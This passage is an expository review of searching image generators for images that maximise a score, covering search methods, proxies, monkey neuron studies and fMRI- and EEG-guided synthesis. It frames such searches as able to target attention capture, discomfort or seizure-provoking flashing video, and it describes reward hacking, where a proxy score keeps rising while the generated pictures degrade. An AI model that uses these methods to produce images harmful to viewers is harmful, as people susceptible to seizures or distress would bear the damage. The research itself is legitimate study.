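# Harmful images found by searching image generators: attention, discomfort and photosensitive seizures

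## How a search over an image generator works and what it can be aimed at

An image generator is a trained model that turns a list of numbers or a text prompt into a picture or a video clip. Changing the numbers changes the picture, so a single generator can make far more pictures than anyone could look through. A computer program can search them for the ones that score highest on a chosen measure. Researchers have run such searches to find pictures that excite a nerve cell, that people find pleasant, or that an image classifier mislabels. A search could also aim at pictures that hold a viewer's attention, frighten or disgust, or at flashing video that provokes an epileptic seizure in a susceptible person. Its success would depend on how efficiently the program searches the generator's output and how closely the score tracks the actual effect on viewers.

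### The search loop

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the loop in a simple form. XDream is a program for finding the images to which a visual neuron responds most strongly, and it repeats four steps:

1. The program supplies a set of latent vectors. A latent vector is the list of numbers from which the generator makes one particular image.
2. The generator turns each latent vector into an image.
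3. Each image receives a single score. The score that the search tries to make as high as possible is the objective.
4. The optimiser, i.e. the procedure that picks the next images to try from the scores so far, proposes new latent vectors, and the cycle starts again.

To test the program more easily, Xiao and Kreiman replaced the neuron with a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to goldfish. The search started from noise and ran for 500 cycles of 20 images, 10,000 images in all. Its best image scored 72.42, compared with 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random photographs and 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million, a picture of a goldfish. Starting again from other random vectors usually changed the final score by less than a tenth, although the highest-scoring images differed in detail.

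The generator limits what any search can find. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used the responses of neurons in macaque monkeys to steer two generators at once, one that makes textures and one that makes photograph-like objects. Both searches used the same optimiser, apart from its step size. In the first visual area of the cortex, the texture search succeeded in all 10 sessions and the object search in none. In an area further along the visual pathway, the two did about equally well (67 and 65 successes out of 106). A search may therefore fail because it used the wrong generator, so its failure is weak evidence that no such image exists.

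### Sampling, evolution and gradients

The simplest search draws *n* latent vectors at random, generates an image from each, and keeps the image that scores best. It needs only a generator and a scorer, and the images can be generated in parallel. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, so the starting noise takes the place of the latent vector. *PreviewDiff* (2026) includes the same method as a baseline for video generators. Returns diminish quickly as *n* grows. When Xiao and Kreiman drew random photographs, the best score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number drawn, so each tenfold increase in that number raised the best score by about the same small amount.

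Evolutionary search uses the scores to decide where to look next. It keeps a population of latent vectors, and in each round it retains the high scorers (selection), mixes numbers from different survivors (recombination) and adds small random changes (mutation). Like plain sampling, it needs only scores, so it works with a neuron or a person, whose inner workings nobody can write down as a formula. But the rounds have to run one after another. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* that populations can become too alike and settle too early, and that badly tuned mutation can push the vectors into regions where the generator makes poor pictures. Even so, their evolutionary searches used 55% to 76% less graphics memory than gradient methods and ran 72% to 80% faster.

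Gradient search requires a scorer that is a differentiable model. The program uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each number in the latent vector would increase the score, then changes all the numbers slightly in those directions and repeats. In a benign example, *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) adjusts the part of a latent vector that controls a photograph's style until a model predicts a milder emotional response, measured as valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is).

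Gradient search requires access to the internals of both the generator and the scorer. It also takes a lot of computation, because in a diffusion model the calculation has to run backwards through every denoising step. Ma and colleagues judged that this required too much computation for most large models, and in their image tests gradient search had no significant advantage over a local search without gradients. Gradient search can also get stuck on a nearby peak in the score that depends on where it started.

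### A viewer's response and a proxy's prediction

In a closed loop, a living viewer's measured response determines which images come next. In *MindPilot* (2026), ten participants rated images from 0 (sad, unpleasant) to 1 (happy, pleasant), and their ratings steered the generator. The group average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. Other experiments have used brain activity as the response. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, recordings of electrical brain activity steered a generator towards the kind of picture a participant had in mind. The participants returned one to three months later and judged the results against control images that the same system had made from random feedback. Such controls matter because ratings can drift over a session without any steering.

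Living viewers are slow and they tire, and if the objective is harmful, they have to undergo the harm to score it. Many searches therefore use a proxy, which is a model or an easy measurement that stands in for the human response of interest. A model trained on old ratings can score images continuously. Another common proxy is the skin conductance response, a brief change in the skin's electrical conductance that experimenters use as a sign of bodily arousal.

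Proxies often correlate only loosely with what they replace. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* compared skin conductance with fear ratings across categories of animal pictures and found a correlation of 0.43. This difference can affect whether a search works. In *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024) found that a search guided by viewers' own ratings raised fear, while one guided by skin conductance did not.

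### A worked example

Suppose, for example, that people rate a generator's random images for unpleasantness on a ten-point scale, and that the ratings follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. According to a table from the University of Washington, the highest of 8 random draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. For 80 draws, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.43. So the most unpleasant of 8 images would average about 4.4 and the most unpleasant of 80 about 5.4, an increase of one point for viewing ten times as many images.

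Now let a proxy do the choosing, one that correlates at 0.5 with the ratings. The image it picks from 80 still stands 2.43 standard deviations above average on the proxy's own scale, but only half of that carries over to people:

3 + 0.5 × 2.43 ≈ 4.2

Selecting from 80 images with this proxy gives slightly worse results than selecting from eight images shown to a viewer. The correlation would have to be about 0.90 for an even chance that the image the proxy ranks highest among 80 is also the one viewers rank highest.

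A weak proxy can make up some of the difference by scoring more images, which is easy for a computer. In this example, it would need about 270 images to match the 4.4 that a viewer gets from 8. This estimate assumes that the correlation of 0.5 holds as well for extreme images as for ordinary ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) first analyses the mild form of the problem, in which the proxy score equals the real rating plus independent noise. Picking high proxy scores then selects partly for high ratings and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the correlation is 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the ratings, so the real rating rises by a quarter as much as the proxy score. In the invented example, the proxy score would be about 7.9 for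 an image that people rate 4.2. The real rating still rises with every increase in *n*.

Over-optimisation is worse than that. It is the state in which a proxy's score keeps rising while the real response no longer does. To measure it in language models, Gao and colleagues let one large model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, and then picked the best of up to 60,000 answers by proxy score. The judge's score rose at first and later fell. It followed the curve

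*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *R* is the real score and *d* measures how far selection has moved the output away from what the model ordinarily produces. The constant α gives the early gain and β the penalty that builds up with distance, so the real score peaks at *d* = α/2β and declines from there. For best-of-*n* sampling, *d* is the square root of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. It creeps up slowly, from 1.1 at 8 samples to 1.8 at 80 and 3.2 at 60,000. Both constants depend on the proxy, and proxies trained on more data held up better. Simple noise of the kind described above cannot produce a decline, so either the noise has some other shape or the proxies go wrong in a further way on unusual answers.

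Image generators show the same pattern, which this literature mostly calls reward hacking. The clearest cases come from retraining a generator to raise a proxy score, which is a stronger intervention than searching its latent vectors. In one run in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a score meant to predict human preference kept rising while the pictures turned garish and over-saturated at around step 160. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that a second, independent score rose with the proxy early in training, then stalled or fell. By then the generator was adding people who weren't in the prompt and drifting towards an anime style.

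Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one generator on several proxies in turn. Training on a proxy that checks for the right objects raised that proxy's score but lowered aesthetic quality, and training on a proxy for human preference did roughly the reverse. Combining the two only partly helped. Duplicated limbs and warped objects appeared under every proxy, which is fairly easy to explain, since the preference proxy scored the clean image higher in only 108 of 202 pairs that each contained a clean and a visibly flawed image.

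Searching the latent vectors does not change the generator, and the damage is milder. When Ma and colleagues selected images by predicted aesthetic score, that score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while the score for how well the images matched their prompts fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

Gradient search at the level of pixels can fail more completely, because tiny changes that mean nothing to a person can greatly alter a model's prediction. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), changes optimised against standard models of brain activity looked like uninterpretable noise. Models made robust to small pixel changes are better guides to human vision. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used them to design alterations that changed which object people reported seeing, though it typically took an alteration about twice as strong to change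 a person's answer as a model's.

Judging the results with a model that wasn't used in the search is a partial safeguard. *NeuroVolve* (2025), for example, optimised images using one model of a person's brain response and ranked them using another. But two models can make the same errors, so claims about how people respond still need to be tested with people.

### What the search can be aimed at

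Researchers often call this kind of search adversarial, meaning that it looks for extreme cases, whatever the searcher's motive. To assess how robust image classifiers were, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolved images that fooled them, with success rates of up to 35% for handwritten digits and 75% for pictures of objects. Neuroscientists run the same loop to learn what a cell responds to. An attacker could run it to hurt someone, and a tester could run it to find the harmful output before an attacker does. Which human response the objective measures matters much more than the searcher's motive, and attention, discomfort and seizures require quite different measurements.

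Attention can be measured by where people look, how long they stay and whether they click. A website can record this behaviour from thousands of visitors at little risk to any of them, so a search for images that attract attention can use people's real responses as its score. These responses are hard to interpret, because a click can come from interest, confusion or alarm, and it also depends on what else was on the screen.

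Discomfort is a feeling, so the viewer's own report is the most direct measure of it. *GANs for digital art in entertainment* notes that people's ratings are biased towards what seems socially acceptable and limited by how well they can introspect, while heart rate and skin conductance register arousal without showing whether the feeling is good or bad. Studies of discomfort therefore do best to collect both kinds of measurement and treat the ratings as the outcome to be explained.

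A photosensitive seizure is an epileptic seizure provoked by flashing light, colour changes or patterns. Only a small minority of people are susceptible, so a clip could appear harmless in tests on a group of ordinary viewers and still be dangerous to broadcast. Using seizures as a score would also be unethical. Clinicians instead look for the photoparoxysmal response, abnormal electrical brain activity evoked by light or patterns, which can occur without a seizure. Broadcasters can check the video itself against published limits on flashing, which puts no viewer at risk.

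## Images evolved to excite single neurons in monkeys

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron in the visual part of the brain fires faster for some images than for others. Neuroscientists traditionally looked for the most effective images by showing an animal hand-picked pictures, so they could easily miss better ones. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) instead used the neurons' firing to steer an image generator. They recorded from macaque monkeys, mainly in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Many neurons there respond to complex things such as faces, bodies or places.

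### The experiment

Six monkeys had electrodes in IT. A seventh had them in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, where neurons respond to edges and stripes. Each electrode recorded from a "site", meaning either a single neuron or a small group of neighbouring neurons whose spikes the equipment could not separate. The monkeys were awake and had learned to keep their eyes on a small spot in the middle of a screen to earn drops of water or juice.

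The search followed the usual loop, with a site's firing rate as the objective:

1. The generator made 40 starting images, all of them blurry grey textures, from latent vectors of 4,096 numbers each.
2. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds.
3. The program scored the image by the site's firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared, minus the background rate.
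4. The ten best latent vectors passed unchanged into the next generation, and recombination and mutation supplied 30 new ones.

A session ran for up to 250 generations and lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the spot. Every generation also included 40 reference images, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings. Because these images stayed the same, responses to them showed whether a site was becoming more or less active during the session.

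In 45 of 46 experiments in IT, the response to the evolved images changed significantly, with an average increase of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Over the same sessions, the average change in the response to the reference images ranged from a fall of 11 to a rise of 9 spikes per second.

One neuron's response to the evolved images rose by about 51 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by about 15. The evolved images developed into a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. Two days later, Ponce and colleagues tested the same neuron with 2,550 natural images, and it responded most strongly to the torsos and faces of monkeys. New searches on other days produced similar but never identical images.

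A site's highest response to an evolved image was significantly greater than its highest response to a natural image in 24 of the 46 experiments. The natural image drew the significantly greater response in one experiment, and the two did not differ significantly in the other 21. At one site, the strongest responses were to photographs of an animal-care worker who visited the monkeys every day in a mask and gown. They exceeded the responses to evolved images by four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum.

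Researchers already know what excites neurons in V1, so it was a useful check. Edges at each site's preferred orientation dominated the images evolved for it. The orientations in the images correlated at 0.59 with the sites' measured preferences, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

Ponce and colleagues also tried searching with a proxy for two IT sites. They fitted a neural-network model to the sites' responses to natural images, used gradients to make images that the model predicted would be highly effective, and showed these to the monkey. These images were less effective than the ones evolved using real firing. The model predicted responses to natural images reasonably well, but it overestimated responses to the images optimised against it and underestimated responses to the evolved ones. The overestimation is the same weakness that produces over-optimisation.

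### How many images a search needs, and how much noise it tolerates

Xiao and Kreiman used 2,800 units in place of neurons, including the goldfish unit, drawn from four layers in each of seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the evolved images generally excited units more strongly than both the best of 10,000 random photographs and the best of the full collection of more than 1.4 million. The two exceptions were early layers, where units respond to simple features. The generator was derived from one of the seven networks, which could have given it an unfair advantage there, but the method also worked on networks with quite different designs and on one trained to recognise places.

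Each of these searches used 10,000 images, the same number as were evolved in the longest monkey sessions (250 generations of 40). Many of the later images bring only small gains. In similar tests by Ponce and colleagues, units made most of their improvement in the first 200 of 500 generations, or about 4,000 images. The choice of starting images had little effect. Starting with the 20 best of 1.4 million photographs improved the result in the deeper layers, but starting with the 20 worst was about as good as starting at random.

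A real neuron produces a different number of spikes each time the same image is shown. To imitate this noise, Xiao and Kreiman replaced each unit's exact score with a random spike count that averaged about 20 for a good image. The search still beat random photographs in four of the five layers they tested, and in two of them it beat the whole collection. They then cut the average for a good image to five spikes, so that two sets of responses to the same images correlated at only 0.08. The search still beat every photograph for around half of the units in all but the deepest layer.

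Noise also changed which optimiser was best. Two alternatives outperformed the evolutionary search in the deeper layers when scores were exact, but not when they were noisy. With noisy scores, the alternative that estimated gradients from small changes in the latent vector often failed to find good images. Evolution is probably the safer choice when the score comes from a living viewer.

### Two generators in parallel

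The texture generator that Wang and Ponce used, DeePSim, is the same type as the one in the 2019 experiment. It makes loose patterns of colour and shape and can imitate almost any photograph fairly well. Their object generator, BigGAN, makes realistic pictures of single objects from only 256 numbers. When the researchers tried to make it reproduce arbitrary photographs, it tended to produce an object whatever the photograph showed.

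The comparison covered 154 usable sessions with two monkeys. Images from the two searches appeared in random order, so a restless monkey or a drifting electrode affected both searches equally.

The texture generator clearly outperformed the object generator in V4, an area between V1 and IT, as it had in V1. It succeeded in 37 of 38 V4 sessions, compared with 20 for the object generator. Its final images also produced stronger firing in both areas. In posterior IT, the two generators tied in success rate and final firing, but when both succeeded, the object generator needed fewer generations, about 18 instead of 22.

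BigGAN's first images were more effective than DeePSim's in all three areas, presumably because a realistic object contains more of what visual neurons respond to than a random texture does. In V1 and V4, DeePSim overtook BigGAN within a few generations. So the generator that starts with more effective images may not reach the most effective ones, and someone comparing a small random sample from each would have picked the wrong generator.

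One possible reason is that V1 neurons prefer stripes at a particular orientation, and BigGAN does not readily make a picture without an object in it. But the two generators also differ in architecture and training, and Wang and Ponce did not separate these factors, so the experiment shows that the choice of generator matters but not which property is responsible.

When the researchers repeated the comparison on units in artificial networks, the texture generator produced higher scores at every depth, including the final layer, which classifies objects. Someone who chose a generator by testing it on these networks would have missed the tie in IT.

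Even a successful search may end on a local peak. In further experiments with four monkeys, Wang and Ponce altered the final BigGAN image step by step in 10 to 20 directions. After successful searches, they found 342 directions in which the changes clearly affected firing, and in 178 of them the response rose to a peak and fell away on both sides. This suggests that the searches had often reached a peak, but a higher one could exist elsewhere in the generator or in images it cannot make.

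### Complexity and where monkeys look

In *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran more than 250 such searches in two monkeys and examined what the resulting images had in common. They first measured the images' complexity. Any image can be rebuilt by adding together simple wave patterns, and a complex image needs more of them, so they divided the number of patterns needed by the total available.

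The images scored about 0.03 at the start of the searches and about 0.16 at the end. Ordinary photographs scored 0.49, and the striped patches that vision scientists often use scored 0.001. Rose and colleagues shuffled the numbers in each final latent vector to find out what the generator produces without guidance from a neuron, and the resulting images scored about 0.22. The firing had therefore steered the search towards a middle level, roughly that of a single object or body part on a plain background, which suggests that busier images do not always excite these neurons more.

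The second part of the study concerned gaze. The monkeys looked freely at 5,223 photographs of animals, cities, objects and their own housing, for one second each. Rose and colleagues cut out the patch where each monkey's gaze first landed. For comparison, they cut out patches at the same positions in other photographs. They then used an image-recognition network to measure how similar each kind of patch was to the evolved images and to the shuffled ones. The median similarities were as follows (monkey A / monkey B):

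| | Patches the monkey looked at | Comparison patches |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved images | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 0.41 |
| Shuffled images | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 0.39 |

The highest similarity is between the evolved images and the patches that drew the monkeys' gaze, and Rose and colleagues concluded that the evolved images contain features that matter to the animal's behaviour. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that guidance from a neuron made the images more like photographs in general but not especially like the places where monkeys look. To two decimal places, the patches the monkeys looked at were 0.05 more similar to the evolved images than the comparison patches were, but they were also 0.05 more similar to the shuffled images.

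An analysis of the images' content supports the idea better. A second network applied labels such as "animal" or "wall" to all the images. It applied animal labels more often to evolved images than to shuffled ones, and more often to the patches the monkeys looked at than to the comparison patches. Furniture labels were also more common in evolved images, but less common in the patches the monkeys looked at.

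The study therefore shows that some of the content that excites these neurons, above all animals, is also what monkeys look at first. This test used photographs and not the evolved images, so it does not show that an evolved image attracts or holds the gaze.

### From firing to experience

An image that makes a neuron fire more than any photograph does will not necessarily be hard for the monkey to look away from, or make it feel something strongly. The field's informal language can suggest that it will. In a video also called *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Kreiman, Livingstone and colleagues (2019) talk about what neurons "like", though Kreiman explains that he means the stimuli that trigger firing.

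The best argument for the inference is that activity in these areas helps determine what an animal sees. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of electrical stimulation experiments, describes how a weak current in a motion-sensitive area biased monkeys' judgements of motion towards the direction the stimulated neurons responded to best. If stimulating such neurons changes perception, an image that drives them unusually hard might produce an unusual perception.

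In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024) made neurons in IT light-sensitive in two monkeys, then trained the animals to report when light activated about a cubic millimetre of the area. On every trial, a picture on the screen also changed briefly. The researchers searched the image generator BigGAN for changes that made the monkeys report stimulation when there had been none. Ordinary changes had this effect on roughly 3% to 6% of trials, while each successful search ended with a family of images that had it on at least 60%. Activity in IT evidently changes what a monkey sees, and a picture can imitate that change.

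A third point in favour is that the effect can extend beyond one site. When Ponce and colleagues optimised images for the average response of a whole electrode array, firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites in three monkeys.

None of this shows that a monkey finds the evolved images irresistible, and the images themselves give good reason to doubt it. One IT site repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background, and another a small black square. Each image was highly effective at exciting its own site, but it is hard to believe that a monkey finds a black square irresistible. Neighbouring sites often evolved quite different images, so if exciting one site were enough, a monkey would have a different irresistible image for almost every electrode.

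Strong firing can also be a response to a small part of a picture. At one IT site, Wang and Ponce's object generator produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, while the texture generator produced a patchwork of colours with a similar orange-red spot in the same place. The two pictures looked very different overall but excited the site equally. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports a similar result in regions that specialise in faces. When the researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photographs of monkeys, the neurons responded mainly to individual features and hardly at all to how they were combined. A viewer sees the whole picture, so the firing of one such neuron is a poor guide to what the picture is like to look at.

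The recording conditions are a further problem. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second while the monkeys stared at a spot for a reward. The monkeys' motivation declined over a session, so the researchers had to reward them more often, even though the images were by then at their most effective at exciting the neurons. Thirst and fatigue probably explain the decline, which certainly isn't a sign that the images had become rewarding. Xiao (2023), in *Seeing Context*, describes a general gap between such simplified experiments and the rich context of natural behaviour.

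Free viewing would also make the effect harder to sustain. The monkeys in the gaze study moved their eyes up to five times a second, and each movement shifts the image to a different part of the retina. Ponce and colleagues found that when they moved, resized or rotated images, the ranking of a site's responses changed more for evolved images than for natural ones. An image tuned to one neuron may therefore lose much of its advantage when the animal looks around.

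A neuron's firing rate does not show whether an experience is pleasant, frightening or dull. Shahbazi and colleagues state that perception "cannot be read out from neural responses", so they used the monkeys' own reports as their objective. Those reports show only that an image resembled the effect of stimulation. Very large changes to the picture fooled the monkeys less often than moderate ones, so the search was matching a particular perception, not finding the most powerful image possible.

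To test directly whether evolved images hold attention, researchers could let monkeys look freely at them next to photographs of similar brightness, contrast and complexity, and measure which the monkeys looked at first and for how long. A preference for the evolved images would be evidence that they hold attention, but it would not show what the monkeys felt, which they cannot report in words.

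## Images designed to activate chosen regions of the human brain

Experimenters can rarely put electrodes in a healthy person's brain, so most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls over several seconds as nearby neurons become more or less active. It measures this in voxels, blocks of tissue a few millimetres across that each contain a great many neurons. The monkey experiments used the firing of neurons to steer a generator image by image, which is hard to do with fMRI because its signal is slow and noisy.

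Researchers therefore usually search with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from an image. They fit the model to existing scans, use a computer to search for the images with the highest predicted response, and then show those images to people in a scanner. This final scan tests whether the predictions hold for such extreme images. If the viewers' scans were not used to fit the model, it also tests whether the predictions hold for new people.

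### An encoding model from eight people, tested on six others

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, ran both tests. They began with the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of scans from eight people who each viewed at least 9,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. For each person, they built a model that predicts the average response of a brain region. An image-recognition network extracts a large set of visual features from the picture. The model then gives most weight to features from one part of the picture, and a linear regression converts the weighted features into a predicted response. They averaged the eight models' predictions to make a group model.

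There were three target regions: fusiform face area 1 (FFA1), which responds strongly to faces; the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies; and visual word form area 1, which responds to written words. For each region, Gu and colleagues assembled four sets of 40 images:

- the photographs with the highest predicted response, out of 72,000 from the dataset
- the photographs whose predicted response was closest to average
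- synthetic images optimised for the highest predicted response
- synthetic images optimised for an average predicted response

The synthetic images came from a version of BigGAN, the object generator in Wang and Ponce's monkey experiments. Six new people, aged 19 to 25, then viewed all 480 images in a scanner for two seconds each. They kept their eyes on a central dot and, to encourage attention, pressed a button whenever an image repeated.

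In all three target regions, the images intended to produce a maximal response produced a significantly stronger one than those intended to produce an average response. This was true of both the photographs and the synthetic images, so predictions based on eight people's scans also held for six other people.

Much of the difference, though, probably comes from what the pictures showed. Neuroscientists originally identified these regions by their responses to faces, bodies and words, and a photograph with an average predicted response in a face region presumably rarely shows a large face. Comparing the optimised images with ordinary photographs of faces would have shown better how much the optimisation itself added.

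The difference in brain response between maximal and average images was larger for people and regions where the group model was more accurate. Gu and colleagues conclude that better models would give more precise control, which is plausible. But part of the relationship probably arises because both measures came from the same scans. If someone's brain responds much more strongly to the maximal images, the model's predictions for that person will also look accurate.

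### Generated images against the best photographs

In FFA1 and the extrastriate body area, responses to the synthetic images and the best photographs did not differ significantly. In the word region, the photographs drew the stronger response. BigGAN had never learned to produce text. Its images for the word region showed things that normally carry writing, such as speedometers, bottles and watches, but the writing was illegible, while the photographs included legible road signs.

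Gu and colleagues also measured neighbouring regions in the same three families. Synthetic images produced stronger responses than photographs in a face region near the front of the temporal lobe and in one part of the fusiform body area. Photographs produced stronger responses in another face region and a second word region.

The anterior face region provides the best evidence that generated images can activate a brain region more strongly than natural ones, particularly since the result recurred in a second session. But the photographs in this comparison were the best ones for FFA1, and they had no detectable advantage over average photographs in the anterior region. A search of the same 72,000 photographs for the ones that most excite the anterior region might have found much stronger ones. The second session also used the same six people, so it does not show that the result would hold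 in others.

These results make it hard to claim that generated images can activate the human brain more strongly than any photograph. Testing that claim requires comparing generated images with the best available photographs for the same region. Where Gu and colleagues made that comparison, the generated images did no better than the photographs. With only six viewers, the study could have missed a modest advantage, but it would probably have detected one as large as that found in many monkey neurons.

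Part of the explanation may be that an fMRI response averages over many neurons. An image that strongly activates one neuron may barely activate its neighbours, so there is less to gain from fine adjustments. Gu and colleagues also note that their search ran without feedback from the viewer, and that photographs are already well suited to regions that specialise in common things such as faces. They suggest that another group of voxels might respond most to a scene missing from photograph collections, such as a zebra riding a bicycle, but the experiment did not test such a target.

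### Personalised images

People's brains responded quite differently to the same pictures. Responses in a target region had a correlation of 0 to 0.35 between any two of the six viewers, and in most cases a person's two responses to the same image agreed more closely than that. An image optimised for one person might therefore work better than one optimised for a group.

Gu and colleagues used the first session's scans to build a personal model for each viewer. Each personal model combined the predictions of the eight original models, weighted to best fit that viewer's responses. Building it required about 2% as much data as the original models.

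In the second session, each person viewed 128 new and old images, all intended to maximise the response in the face region FFA1. They included images optimised for that person, images optimised for the other five people, and images from the first session's group model. Because all the images had the same target, comparing them was a stricter test than comparing maximal images with average ones.

The table gives the response to a person's own synthetic images minus the response to each alternative. The scale is normalised, and one unit should be close to one standard deviation of a region's responses. An asterisk marks a difference that stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

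| Face region, from back to front | Synthetic images for the group | Synthetic images for other people | Photographs for the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| FFA1 (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| FFA2 | 0.08 | 0.11* | −0.08* |
| Medial temporal face region | 0.21* | 0.18* | −0.01 |
| Anterior temporal face region | 0.12 | 0.13* | 0.10* |

Personalisation made no detectable difference in the target region, but it helped in regions further forward by roughly a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation. Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains differ more at later stages of face processing, such as recognising who someone is. However, their test for a steady increase from back to front was not significant. Personalising the choice of photographs did not help at all, and the group's photographs produced a stronger response in one of the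 later face regions.

*NeuroVolve* takes personalisation further, but uses model predictions instead of new scans. For each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, its program altered the same 1,000 photographs to raise the predicted response in one of six visual regions. In all six regions, the 50 highest-scoring altered images for one person resembled each other more than they resembled another person's. The top unaltered photographs showed a significant difference of this kind in only two regions.

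For example, two people's highest-scoring photographs for the face area included young children, and their generated images exaggerated that. A second encoding model ranked the photographs, but nobody showed the generated images to those eight people, so the differences between their images could partly reflect quirks of the models. When the researchers ranked photographs by measured responses instead, the pattern of similarities between people significantly matched that of the generated images only in the face area.

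### Steering the amygdala

NeuroVolve did use a scanner for a different target, the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. Its search method takes less computation than running gradients through a whole diffusion model. The generator works from a list of numbers that summarises a picture's content, and the encoding model predicts the brain's response directly from that list. The program adjusts the list by gradient search, so the generator only has to draw a picture when someone wants to see or check the result.

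The researchers selected the 65 photographs with the highest predicted responses, the 65 with the lowest and the 65 with the most neutral. They then made two altered versions of each neutral photograph, one to raise the predicted response and one to lower it. Six new people viewed all 325 images twice.

The images altered to raise the amygdala's response excited it more than the neutral photographs they came from. Their effect did not differ significantly from that of the best photographs (p = 0.87). The photographs with the lowest predictions drew a significantly weaker response than the neutral ones, but the images altered to lower the response did not (p = 0.09).

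The generated images may have had slightly less effect than they could have, because the program stopped each search as soon as the predicted change reached 95% of its maximum. It stopped there because longer searches tended to produce very similar pictures. The main analysis averaged over the six viewers and treated the images as the sample, so its results apply more to pictures of this kind than to people in general. Gu and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, did not allow for variation between individual images, so its results may not extend to other pictures.

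The search for strong amygdala responses mostly produced faces with intense expressions, including smiles and open mouths with visible teeth. The search for weak responses produced buildings and vehicles without people. A strong amygdala response therefore does not mean a picture is frightening or unpleasant, and a search that used it as a proxy for fear could easily produce smiling faces.

The generated images also affected other parts of the brain. Across 378 regions, the pattern of changes from neutral was similar for generated images and photographs intended to raise amygdala activity (a correlation of 0.82). But several mid-level visual areas responded more strongly to the generated images than to the matching photographs, whether the images were meant to raise or lower amygdala activity. This is probably because the generator tends to add bright colours and textures.

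### Steering with scalp recordings and with ratings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is much faster than fMRI but mixes signals from large areas of the brain. *MindPilot* uses EEG to steer a diffusion model, though most of the results come from simulation.

In the simulations, neural networks replaced the viewer by predicting the EEG that an image would evoke. Their predictions correlated at about 0.33 with real recordings from ten people, and noise in the recordings limited the possible correlation to an estimated 0.39 or so. The program searched for images whose simulated EEG resembled the response to a target picture, without using the picture itself. The similarity between the EEG responses averaged 0.60 for random images and 0.85 for the best step of the search. In a separate comparison, the generated pictures also looked more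 like the target than those produced with random guidance, scoring 0.71 versus 0.57 on a standard measure of image similarity.

Real brains would probably be harder to steer than simulated ones. In *MindPilot*, a decoder identified pictures considerably better from simulated EEG recordings than from real ones. The simulated signals are evidently cleaner or more regular, so gains measured on them may overstate what the method can do with a person.

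Two experiments did involve people, the same ten in each. In the first, participants memorised a target picture for a minute, then viewed other pictures for five seconds each while their EEG guided the search. Their ratings of the pictures' similarity to the target rose over the ten steps. When analysing how well the EEG scores matched these ratings, the researchers excluded four participants because of poor recordings, but they documented no numerical rule for exclusion.

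In the second experiment, the emotion task, participants viewed each picture for two seconds and then rated it. These ratings, rather than EEG, steered the search towards pleasant pictures, and the average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

An increase of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 is noticeable, but it is unclear how much of it came from the generator. The starting pool contained 127 pictures, most of them from collections that psychologists use to evoke particular emotions, and the program could either retrieve a picture from the pool or make a new one. Showing more of the pleasant photographs would alone have raised the average. *MindPilot* also does not describe a comparison run with random feedback. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that ratings can steer a sequence of pictures towards happier ones. It did not test whether ratings can steer towards unpleasant pictures, or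 whether generated pictures evoke stronger feelings than existing ones.

### When images found on a model also work on people

Using a model to search for images is useful only if people respond to the same features as the model. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with object recognition, because people can report what they see. For several years, they generally assumed that people were immune to the tiny adversarial changes that make a network mislabel a photograph.

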